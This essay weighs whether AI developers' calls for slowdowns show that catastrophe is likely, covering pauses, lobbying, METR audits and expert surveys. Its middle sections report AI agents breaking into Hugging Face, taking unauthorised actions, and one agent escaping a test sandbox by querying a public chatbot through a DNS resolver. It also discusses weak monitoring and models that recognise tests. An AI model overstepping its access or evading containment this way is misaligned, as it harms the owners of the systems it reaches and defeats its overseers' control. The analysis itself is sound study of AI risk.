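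Biologists could also reduce their uncertainty by experiment. Under the 1976 guidelines, for example, they had to feed the most heavily disabled bacteria to animals to check that the bacteria were safe. Experiments can answer some questions about AI, but probably not the most important one. Xerxes Dotiwalla, who works on AI safety at Google, commented on the July statement that developers can test whether an AI system behaves well, but cannot yet test whether it will keep doing so "when it matters". Ignorance justified a pause of months in 1974, when scientists had a good idea of how to end it. The same reason could support a much longer pause in AI development, or one with no clear end.

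One difference Grace noted in 2015 was that leading biologists had organised the response to recombinant DNA, whereas AI researchers rarely led efforts to deal with AI's risks. That difference has largely disappeared. In 2026 the chief scientists of several AI companies signed the July statement.

### What defenders of the argument can reply

Defenders can concede that a call for a slowdown is weak evidence by itself and point out that many of the people making these calls have also said directly what they fear. In her comment on the July statement, Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, a manager at Anthropic, called the industry's attempt to build things smarter than humans without knowing how to control them "an insane and suicidal thing to do". Michael Tontchev, who leads work on Meta's platform for safety tests, compared trying to outsmart a superintelligence with playing chess against one: "You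 will just lose."

This is a good reply, but it relies on what people have said about the risk, not on their calls to slow down. Once Hubinger has given his estimate, his signature on a request for tools adds very little evidence of what he believes. The reply also covers only the people who have stated their views. Mowshowitz thinks the July statement shows "unmistakably" that many employees are terrified of what might happen next. In the same post, he praises its wording for letting people sign without endorsing "a particular view of the risks we face". The more that wording attracted people with different views, the less a signature reveals about what any one of them believes.

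A developer can also write at length about a danger without calling it likely. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) described several ways AI could do enormous harm, but wrote that nothing in the essay was "intended to communicate certainty or even likelihood". When he published it in January, before the Hugging Face break-in, he thought much stronger action would require stronger evidence of "imminent, concrete danger". He has become more worried since, but the essay was not meant as a forecast.

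Defenders also respond to the point about small probabilities by arguing that a modest chance of extinction is alarming enough. Soares argued this in his response to the July statement, which Mowshowitz reprinted. He described experts as disagreeing over whether AI has a 2% to 20% chance of destroying civilisation or a chance above 90%, and wrote that if engineers disagreed in this way about a bridge, it would be closed immediately.

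He is right that nobody should have to prove a disaster likely before taking precautions. But a driver who avoids a bridge because it has a 2% risk of collapse does not believe that it will fall. If developers' calls show only that they consider the risk too large to ignore, the calls support a case for precaution, like the one Sanders made in December, but not the stronger claim that catastrophe is likely.

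Deciding whether to pause AI development is also harder than deciding whether to close a bridge. Closing a bridge reliably keeps people off it, and they can usually cross somewhere else. A pause in AI development protects people only if it covers every developer who might cause the catastrophe, or if the developers it doesn't cover use the extra time well. So two engineers who agree that the risk is 10% can disagree about whether to pause.

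## Are the developers sincere? Commercial interest and costly acts

Anthropic filed confidentially to sell shares to the public on 1 June 2026. On 4 June it called for the option to slow AI development, and on 9 June it released two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) gives these dates and adds that investors valued the company at $965 billion the week before the filing. The third premise of the argument from the builders' alarm is that developers mean what they say, and timing like this makes many people doubt it. Sceptics have suggested several commercial motives, and the evidence for some is much better than for others.

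### Alarm as advertising

A company that warns its product may soon escape human control also tells customers and investors that the product is very powerful. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, said of the June text, "I don't think it's a genuine call to slow down." He thought Amodei wanted to "keep going full speed ahead". Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, complained that the big AI companies were all jumping on a "hype train" about recursive self-improvement. Altman had earlier dismissed Anthropic's approach as "fear-based marketing", according to Fudan University, though by September he was publicly agreeing with Amodei.

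The June text works as an advertisement. Claude's ability to make training code run 52 times as fast might worry a regulator, but it would please a prospective shareholder.

But fear is a strange way to win over everyone else, and people with money at stake have told Amodei so. 凤凰网's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a Chinese translation of a profile in The Information, describes a meeting at which a director proposed a publicity campaign about AI's benefits in areas such as drug discovery. Amodei immediately refused because he thought the stakes this time were existential. Anthropic later ran a television advertisement during the World Cup that opened with gloomy images such as a row of gravestones. In August the investor Gavin Baker complained that Amodei's warnings were turning the public against AI and feeding opposition to data centres, which suggests that alarm is not simply good for business.

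### Rules that keep rivals out

David Sacks, a technology investor who used to advise President Trump on AI, accuses Amodei of regulatory capture, meaning that Anthropic frightens the government into passing strict rules that it can easily follow but start-ups and developers of open models cannot. In August 2026 he warned that a "DMV for AI", named after the American offices that license drivers, would leave models waiting in long queues for approval. Kahn (2026) reported the charge and Amodei's reply in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*.

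Amodei said that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow frontier companies and help their smaller competitors. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies with revenue or training budgets below a set amount, or cover only the most capable models. This should reassure start-ups, but it is less reassuring for a developer of open models that reaches the frontier, because it would lose the exemptions and could not recall a model that people had already downloaded. Amodei says he wants rules that leave room for open models while addressing their particular risks, but those aims may conflict.

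Kahn points out that large restaurant chains probably find food safety rules easier to follow than small restaurants do, yet San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants and diners are better off with the rules. So AI rules could be worth having even if Sacks is right about who gains from them.

Dave Karpf, who has spent years analysing technology executives' writings, made a subtler version of the charge in September. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he thinks that Amodei believes what he writes, but he describes the September plan as "a series of proposals that all benefit Anthropic", which the company can revise whenever they get in its way. He notes that Amodei wants the government to require testing of the kind Anthropic already does. A company that sincerely thinks its own practices are best would also recommend them, so this overlap doesn't establish Amodei's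 motive.

### A slowdown that protects the leader

Holger Mueller, an analyst at Constellation Research, asked in June whether Anthropic wanted to freeze the competition while it was ahead or slow its rivals and gain room for its own work. Fudan University says a pause would make it harder for new companies to enter the market.

A slowdown can help or hurt the leading company, depending on its design. A ban on all new training would keep the companies in their current order, which helps the leader. A limit on capability hurts the leader, which reaches it first and has to wait while the others catch up. Anthropic's 14-day waiting period applies only to models that advance the frontier, so a company in second place could avoid it. Amodei's proposals on chip exports do aim to preserve a lead, but he says so openly, and it is America's lead over China.

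Companies that are behind can also gain from a pause. Musk signed the 2023 letter while he was starting an AI company that did not yet have a model.

### Attention to distant dangers

In 2023 Gebru and colleagues accused the Future of Life Institute of drawing attention away from harm that AI companies were already causing. One could likewise accuse the companies of talking about superintelligence so that regulators will leave their current products alone.

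Karpf took a similar position in 2026. He cited former Federal Trade Commission head Lina Khan's argument that the commission could enforce existing rules much more aggressively and hold AI companies liable for harm their products cause. He thinks it is a mistake to let the industry design a new system for itself instead.

The Internet Governance Project feared that the warnings in Anthropic's June call would encourage officials to treat AI as a weapon and give security agencies more control over it. Two days before the call, President Trump had ordered agencies to develop a classified test for frontier models. Developers could voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access to these models before releasing them to other partners. The project also asked whether Anthropic was sincere about consulting outsiders, and said it looked forward to an invitation.

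There is some evidence against deliberate diversion. Amodei supports keeping companies liable, which is roughly what Khan wants. Hoes and Gilardi also found that ordinary readers were not diverted, though a regulator with a small staff may still have to choose which risks to address.

### If they believed it, why not stop?

Many people find it hard to accept that someone could think AI might kill everyone and still build it. The usual reply is that if one company stopped, the others would carry on and the danger would remain. Axios called this a "classic prisoner's dilemma", in which each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off.

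An invented example shows what this reply depends on. Companies A and B each choose to slow down or race. If they make the same choice, each earns a profit of 10 points. If only one races, it earns 20 and the other earns 2. The chance of catastrophe is 2% if both slow down, 8% if one races and 10% if both race. Each company counts a catastrophe as a loss of 100 points, so each percentage point of risk lowers its expected result by 1 point. The table gives A's expected result first and B's second.

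| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 8, 8 | −6, 12 |
| A races | 12, −6 | 0, 0 |

A does better by racing, whatever B does. It gets 12 instead of 8 if B slows down, and 0 instead of −6 if B races. B faces the same choice, so both race and get 0, although each would have had 8 if both had slowed down.

Now suppose a law imposes a fine worth 7 points on any company that races. Racing then brings A only 5 if B slows down and −7 if B races, so A should slow down in either case. A company can therefore race today and sincerely ask for a law against racing.

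But the example assumes that A cares only ten times as much about catastrophe as about its ordinary profit. Suppose A counts a catastrophe as a loss of 1,000 points. If B races, A gets 10 − 100 = −90 by racing too and 2 − 80 = −78 by slowing down alone. A should now slow down even though B won't, because its restraint cuts the risk from 10% to 8%. If A's restraint made no difference and the risk stayed at 10%, A would get 2 − 100 = −98 by slowing down, and it should race however bad it thought a catastrophe would be.

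The more a company fears catastrophe, the more its defence of continuing development depends on the claim that stopping alone would not make anyone safer. That claim is most plausible for a company that its rivals could easily replace, and less so for a leader whose progress helps the others. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, argue that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because Chinese developers train on the outputs of American models and could steal American methods. Amodei accepts that being ahead "accelerates the field".

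In another defence, which he calls the Race to the Top, he argues that a careful company at the frontier makes the others safer by example. He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. If he is right, Anthropic's departure would raise the risk, and a frightened person could have good reason to stay. But he also writes that the method works to some extent for a company that is not in the lead, so it is a better defence of keeping up with the frontier than of pushing it forward.

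Some AI companies argue that they can't slow down alone because their rivals would continue. This argument becomes an excuse when a company uses it to refuse precautions that would hardly affect its competitive position, or when the company says it would obey a rule that applied to every developer and then lobbies for a weak one.

### Pauses after accidents

An insincere company can easily call for a slowdown, so what companies have done is better evidence of sincerity than what they have said. The evidence is especially good if the act was a costly signal, meaning one that required so much sacrifice that an insincere company would avoid it. Such an act is much more likely from a sincere company than from an insincere one, so its likelihood ratio is well above 1.

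OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and some of its largest training runs were still on hold in mid-August. On 20 September another of its agents escaped during a test of how well it could search for information. The agent was not supposed to reach the internet, but it found that it could send questions to a public chatbot through a DNS resolver, the service that translates web addresses into numerical ones. On 25 September OpenAI announced it was pausing the training of its most advanced models again until it had closed the gap and tested the system for others, as Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*.

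Anthropic disclosed at the start of September that it had also paused some work. After its own agents took unauthorised actions, it stopped outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and suspended the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, and product teams stopped developing new features. Most of the training had resumed by the time the company disclosed the pause. In *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, Mills and Sabin (2026) wrote of the two companies that "neither is stopping".

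Losing weeks of work sets a company back in a close race, but an insincere company would probably have accepted the loss too, because its agents had just broken into other people's computers and another break-in could bring lawsuits, angry customers and new laws. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, thought the two companies were now competing to look the most attentive to safety without losing customers to each other. Anthropic had begun moving the engineers in April, before the July incidents, so that move is harder to explain as damage control, but a company with valuable models also has commercial reasons to protect them from thieves.

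Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher, welcomed the pauses but told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", not "ad hoc decisions to slow down".

### The six-week delay

Anthropic came closer to that on 30 November, when Amodei announced it had put off training its next generation of models by at least six weeks. He said no accident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic would use the time to make its models safer and harder to steal. The company might extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Separately, it paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

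Lifland and his fellow forecasters estimate that the delay sets back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about one day for every two or three weeks of waiting. They think their model slightly underestimates the effect. The effect is small because Anthropic put off one training run and continued its other research. They estimate that the 14-day waiting period would have a larger effect if Anthropic applied it to every new model, delaying full automation of AI research by about two weeks and of nearly all white-collar work by about four. But Anthropic adopted the wait "as an experiment", in words that Häggström quotes, so it could drop the practice without breaking a promise.

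Anthropic had just listed on the stock market, and its shares rose by roughly 7% when trading opened after it announced the delay, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. Investors may have been reacting to rumours over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption, so the rise does not show that the delay cost the company nothing. It does make it hard to argue that shareholders punished the company for its caution.

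Anthropic also had its reputation to think about. Days before its shares began trading, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. On the first day of trading, more than 100 people protested outside the company's headquarters, and Coxon spoke to them. A company that cared only about its image might well have announced a delay that month.

The transfer of staff is more persuasive evidence of sincerity than the delay. Amodei said that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff indefinitely to alignment, security and related work, and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. If Anthropic cared only about winning, it would want those people working on its next model. Outsiders can't yet tell how long the staff will stay in their new jobs.

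### Refusals that lost revenue

In October Amodei defended his company's record by listing decisions that had cost it something. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), these included holding the Mythos model back for four months and turning away companies under Chinese control.

Anthropic gave up sales by withholding a finished model, but it also publicised its claim that the model was too dangerous to sell. It gave access to about 40 organisations at first, including Microsoft, Google and Apple, and later to about 150. An insincere company could have done this for publicity, though four months is a long time to forgo the full income from its best product.

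Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is much harder to dismiss. The company wanted a written promise that the military would not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon refused and threatened to list Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. Anthropic did not back down and lost a $200 million contract, as 虎嗅网's *Anthropic：嘴上安全，心里生意？* (2026) reports. In February the president told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the company said in court that the government's action would cost it billions of dollars in revenue that year. Its defiance may have helped its brand, but few companies would choose to lose that much money for publicity.

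That makes the refusal a costly signal of Anthropic's opposition to surveillance and to weapons that choose their own targets. It isn't evidence of a belief in catastrophe, because someone who thought superintelligence was centuries away could have refused the same contract. Still, the episode is a reason to think Amodei will sometimes accept large losses for his principles, which lends some credibility to his other statements.

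Karpf writes of Amodei, "He is not worried enough to delay going public." In the week of the September essay, OpenAI said it would not list its shares in 2026 because its work on safety and alignment was unfinished, while Anthropic went ahead and listed in November. People familiar with Anthropic's plans argued that listing fits its promises about safety, because a public company faces more disclosure and outside scrutiny. Anthropic also has a trust whose members can remove most of the board if safety and profit conflict. Neither company's choice is a good test of sincerity, since a company may list because it needs money for chips, or wait because it expects a better price later.

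### Inviting inspectors

Anthropic has also begun working with embedded evaluators, the outside inspectors Amodei promised in September to let in. By doing so, the company risks embarrassing reports and leaks of its methods. An insincere company would avoid independent inspectors, so how strongly this suggests sincerity depends on how independent the inspectors are.

Karpf doubts that they can be. Bank supervisors, on whom Amodei modelled the idea, have power because the government sends them and can fine the bank. Karpf asks who would pay the evaluators at Anthropic. He has seen the company advertise junior jobs at around $400,000 a year, and he expects an inspector who earns a fifth as much to apply for one eventually. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before Enron collapsed. He quotes another critic, SE Gyges, who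 wrote that METR has "no authority over Anthropic that cannot be revoked at Anthropic's discretion".

Anthropic could still remove the evaluators, but they have some protection because it promised to let them in and would have to remove them publicly. Amodei's later proposal to make evaluators compulsory would answer Karpf's main complaint if the law also specified who chooses and pays them.

### The leaked bill

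A company that says it cannot slow down alone should want a law that binds everyone, so its lobbying is a particularly good test of its sincerity. On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to a few congressional offices.

The draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Companies could pay their own evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises these terms and quotes an Anthropic spokesperson calling them "sensible policies".

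Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bill that members of Congress had introduced in July. He found Anthropic's version much weaker:

- Evaluators would certify themselves, with no licence and no official standards to meet.
- To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would give no special weight to the department's view or the evaluators'.
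- The court would have to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to its developer and users. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noted that it would not have to consider the harm of leaving the model alone.
- State legislatures and courts could no longer suspend a model because of catastrophic risk.

Hashim did find the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on company security, escapes from testing and the risks of automated AI research. The draft would also leave state laws on child safety in place, which is weak evidence against the charge that Anthropic uses warnings of catastrophe to distract lawmakers from present harms.

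The requirement of an imminent risk is hard to reconcile with what Anthropic's staff say they fear. Hubinger fears that AI could kill everyone, but no one could prove to a judge that a particular model is about to do it. Someone with that fear would want developers to show that a model is safe, yet the draft would make the government show that it is dangerous.

Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Calvin said the bill made him "viscerally angry", and that Anthropic promised to revise part of it. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's dealings with the federal government, said that the draft left out some things Anthropic would like to see in law, and that the ideas in Amodei's September essay were too new to include. Mowshowitz (2026) replied in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*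 that a company that circulates a bill is in effect asking for what is in it.

Anthropic gave up very little by proposing this bill, and an insincere company could easily have written it. The bill is the strongest evidence for the sceptics, but it does not fit Sacks's theory very well. A company trying to burden smaller rivals with paperwork would have asked for stricter rules and more powerful officials. The draft looks more like ordinary lobbying by a company that wants to limit what the government can do to it. Hashim suggests that Anthropic was protecting itself from an administration that had already targeted it, which is understandable after the fight with the Pentagon.

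Six weeks later, Amodei published principles for a law that would leave both the government and the states with more power than the draft would. He may have changed his mind on his own or because of the reaction to the leak. The next bill that Anthropic circulates privately will be better evidence than either essay. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), published between the leak and the second essay, concluded that the company sometimes does admirable things at substantial cost and at other times is deeply disappointing.

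### The antitrust lawsuit

On 18 September four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development, which would make subscriptions less valuable. According to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs date most of the coordination to 12 September, when Amodei published his essay and three rivals agreed with him. They also cite the July employees' statement as an earlier stage of the coordination.

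The calls can't be both empty publicity, as the sceptics say, and an agreement with real effects on the product, as the plaintiffs claim. If they are empty publicity, nobody has slowed down and subscribers have lost nothing. The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, doesn't dismiss the danger. He said AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between powerful companies control its safety.

Amodei had anticipated the legal problem, and in his essay he asked the government for a "narrow waiver" to allow certain conversations about safety. Altman replied that the companies did not need to wait for an exemption before starting work. Publishing the calls therefore carried some legal risk, which makes them slightly more credible. However, a lawsuit would hurt a large company less than falling behind its competitors.

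The lawsuit also bears on the race reply. Antitrust law gives companies a real reason to ask for the government's help instead of agreeing among themselves to slow down. But as Huamani (2026) noted in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, the plaintiffs object only to "collective restraint", not to a company that decides on its own to slow down for safety. So a company cannot use this case to explain why it hasn't slowed down by itself.

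### Honest mistakes and self-interested truths

A company's claim can be true even if the company benefits from making it. Anthropic gained wide publicity in April by announcing that Mythos could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. The Internet Governance Project, which criticizes the company's warnings, still accepts that Claude's ability to find such flaws poses real risks to people who use software.

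The critics also have financial interests. Sacks and Baker are investors. The heads of Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta, who have also criticised Amodei directly or indirectly, run companies that make money from the spread of AI. Anyone who dismisses a warning solely because the speaker has a financial interest would have to dismiss these critics' reassurances too.

Sincere people can also be badly wrong. When Amodei worked at OpenAI, before he had his own company to promote, his safety team worried that GPT-3 might reach the level of AGI. 凤凰网 reports that the worry arose before training began and delayed a $1 billion investment from Microsoft by months. A team that risked so much money over a model it hadn't yet built was probably sincere. When OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, it could write fluent paragraphs but often failed at simple arithmetic.

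## Are the developers well placed to know, and do experts agree?

The false alarm over GPT-3 shows why the argument from the builders' alarm also needs its fourth premise, that AI developers are well placed to know whether AI threatens human survival. Most people can't judge this by studying the technology themselves, and some distinguished computer scientists say the developers are mistaken.

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) suggested several ways for a layperson to choose between experts who disagree.

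### How a layperson can compare experts

Goldman defines an expert as someone who knows many truths about a subject, far more than most people do, and can use them to answer new questions. A reputation for expertise is not enough. By this definition, a person can be an expert on training neural networks without being an expert on what a superintelligence would do, because nobody yet has a body of established truths about that.

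He compares the layperson to a juror who hears two eyewitnesses contradict each other. The juror did not see the crime but can still find out whether each witness was there and has good eyesight. AI developers were there when their companies trained the models, but nobody has witnessed the catastrophe that some of them fear.

Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a layperson might use:

- the arguments each expert gives, and how each answers the other's;
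- how many other experts agree with each side;
- what other experts think of the two, including their formal credentials;
- the experts' interests and biases;
- their past records.

Comparing experts' credentials does little to settle whether AI could cause a catastrophe. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who fear that it could, shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun, who thinks the fear is misplaced.

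Laypeople have trouble judging experts' arguments because many of the claims are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that only a specialist can check them. If one expert always has an answer to the other's evidence and the other never does, that is some sign of who knows more, but Goldman warns that quick, smooth answers may only show practice at debating. In June 2023 Bengio and Tegmark debated LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell in Toronto on whether AI research poses an existential threat. The audience moved a few percentage points towards the sceptics, though most people still thought that AI research posed such a threat. The vote is very weak evidence about AI because it partly reflects how well the speakers performed.

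Past records are more promising, because a claim that only specialists can check today may become easy to check later. Most people can't check an astronomer's calculation of an eclipse, but they can see whether the eclipse happens when predicted. Hubinger's estimate of the chance of extinction can never be checked this way, so a layperson has to look at AI developers' other predictions and decide how similar they are to it.

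*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic and casts doubt on whether people in this position can reliably reach a better justified judgement. That doubt may be justified for the catastrophe claim as a whole, but some parts of the claim are easier to check, including whether developers have information that outsiders lack.

### What the developers can see

In November 2026 METR published the best outside evidence so far about what a frontier developer knows. Its staff had been at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, investigating how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They did the equivalent of about two and a half people's full-time work, interviewing about fifteen Anthropic employees and examining internal data on unreleased models, computing and staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice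 as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment except free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing the data.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is an index combining scores on many tests, on which Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval, 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other companies' models, the figure fell to 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to the tests than its rivals'.

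METR tentatively guessed that AI's own contribution accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, noted that METR was more confident that faster growth in computing did not explain the acceleration. Lorica also pointed out that much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, so the result may not apply to messier work.

A doubling in the overall pace of progress implies a much larger change in how fast researchers work, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the project. Capabilities grow because companies use more computing and because they find better methods. If each used to contribute one unit of growth a year, the total was two. To reach four with no change in the growth of computing, methods must contribute three units, which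 means improving three times as fast. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three.

Finding better methods takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power stays the same, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labour, so making discoveries three times as fast takes nine times the labour. Cotra's range of a two- to threefold speedup therefore corresponds to four to nine times the labour. She raises this to about ten because the easy discoveries have already been made. Each step relies on a simplified model, and she calls the result very uncertain.

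Outsiders had mostly missed the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that people who looked only at released models could reasonably see one jump, with Mythos, and otherwise no change in the rate of progress. The unreleased models ruled out that interpretation. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 that year, and Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected much acceleration either. Amodei had written in September that progress had become drastically faster, and he was right before outsiders could check. This is good evidence that developers know more than outsiders about how fast AI is advancing.

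### What Anthropic withheld

The public cannot see most of the evidence behind METR's conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The company said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. This reason is plausible, especially for a company that wants the industry to slow down, but it is also convenient for Anthropic.

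An earlier gap between Anthropic's public and private statements is more awkward. In August the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said a factor above two seemed plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

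The difference mattered because Anthropic's threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" is a doubling attributable to AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the mid-July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Shortly before its shares began trading, Anthropic told investors that it might "imminently" meet the threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has.

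Goldman allows that a layperson can have good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons, without knowing what the expert's reasons are. Here that means trusting METR. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) says flatly that it is not. Gyges quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

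METR has also criticized Anthropic's claims, though. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because Anthropic relied on a staff survey that was too small and too crudely worded to show much about the overall risk. METR also told readers how much of its November evidence was missing, which a friendly reviewer could have left vague.

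### What the risk reports cover

METR's October review examined whether Anthropic's models might cause catastrophic harm by pursuing goals of their own, a question much closer to the catastrophe claim. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied only on the company's internal report, without the deeper access that METR had in the November project. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither.

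Their best guess was that Anthropic had been right to call the risk low as of July 2026. They thought so mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect an increase in risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of its public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

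So the public report would have left readers too reassured about the monitoring, and Anthropic's staff had information that justified more worry. But the staff also have blind spots. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, the company disclosed that it had gone eleven months without noticing a gap in one of the filters against chemical and biological misuse. It also raised its rating of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that the company's models may have stronger hidden abilities than it believes, and may more often realise when someone is testing them.

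These documents assess existing models, so Hubinger can consistently accept a rating of "low" for those and still stand by his estimate, which covers future systems. But Anthropic has no superintelligence for him to study. His inside knowledge helps him judge how soon one might arrive and how well current alignment methods work, but he has to extrapolate to estimate what it would do. Outsiders can question that extrapolation without seeing anything confidential.

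### Building AI and predicting its effects

Developers have an impressive record on one narrow kind of prediction. In 2020, Kaplan, Amodei and several colleagues showed that a language model's loss, its average error in predicting text, falls in a regular way as its size, training data and computing increase. OpenAI later used this pattern to predict GPT-4's final loss accurately from much smaller models, trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the computing. But nobody could tell from the predicted loss what people would use GPT-4 for.

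In his best-known failed prediction, Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists, because it was obvious that deep learning would do better than them within five years. Computers did get good at reading scans, but hospitals kept hiring radiologists, who also consult with other doctors, carry out procedures and take responsibility for diagnoses. Hinton was a leading expert on neural networks, but that gave him little insight into how hospitals work.

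In March 2025, Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and essentially all of it in twelve. Most of the software industry was still far below 90% that September, six months later. Even at Anthropic, Claude's share of merged code in May 2026, two months after the twelve-month deadline, was more than 80%, which is a large share but not essentially all.

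Still, dismissing the prediction would have been a worse mistake. Amodei correctly predicted that AI would soon write most of the code at a leading company, but he was wrong about how quickly everyone else would follow. Like Hinton, he predicted what the technology could do better than how fast people would adopt it.

Developers can also misjudge how AI affects their own work. In early 2025 METR ran a randomised trial in which 16 experienced programmers were allowed to use AI on some tasks but not others. They thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower. The tools have improved enormously since, so the result can't be applied to programmers today, but it shows how far people's impressions can differ from the measured effect.

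In a later survey on AI use, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but said their work was only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they remembered the trial. According to Cotra, Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold gain from their internal models. Her own calculation gives a similar figure, but its assumptions are loose, so it only weakly supports theirs.

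The catastrophe claim combines both kinds of question. Developers have done well on questions about capabilities, and whether companies can build superintelligence soon is mostly a question of that kind. They have no special record of success on questions that also depend on institutions, such as whether people would notice a dangerous system in time, restrict it or give it control of important equipment. Nobody has a track record on whether an AI system with the wrong goals would kill everyone.

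### What surveys of experts found

The largest survey on these questions, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, is now three years old. Katja Grace, who also wrote the study of Asilomar, and her colleagues at AI Impacts ran it in October 2023 and published it in January 2024. They invited researchers who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 of them, about 15%, replied.

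In one question, respondents estimated the probability that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". This is close to the catastrophe claim. The median answer was 5%, but a minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to about 16%. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents put the chance of an outcome this bad at 10% or more. About two-thirds also thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones.

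The answers were sensitive to wording, so they need to be quoted with care. When Grace and her colleagues asked a different group about the same outcome happening because people could not control AI, the median rose from 5% to 10%. These medians can't both be right, because a catastrophe from one cause cannot be more likely than a catastrophe from any cause. Respondents also gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but when the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2116.

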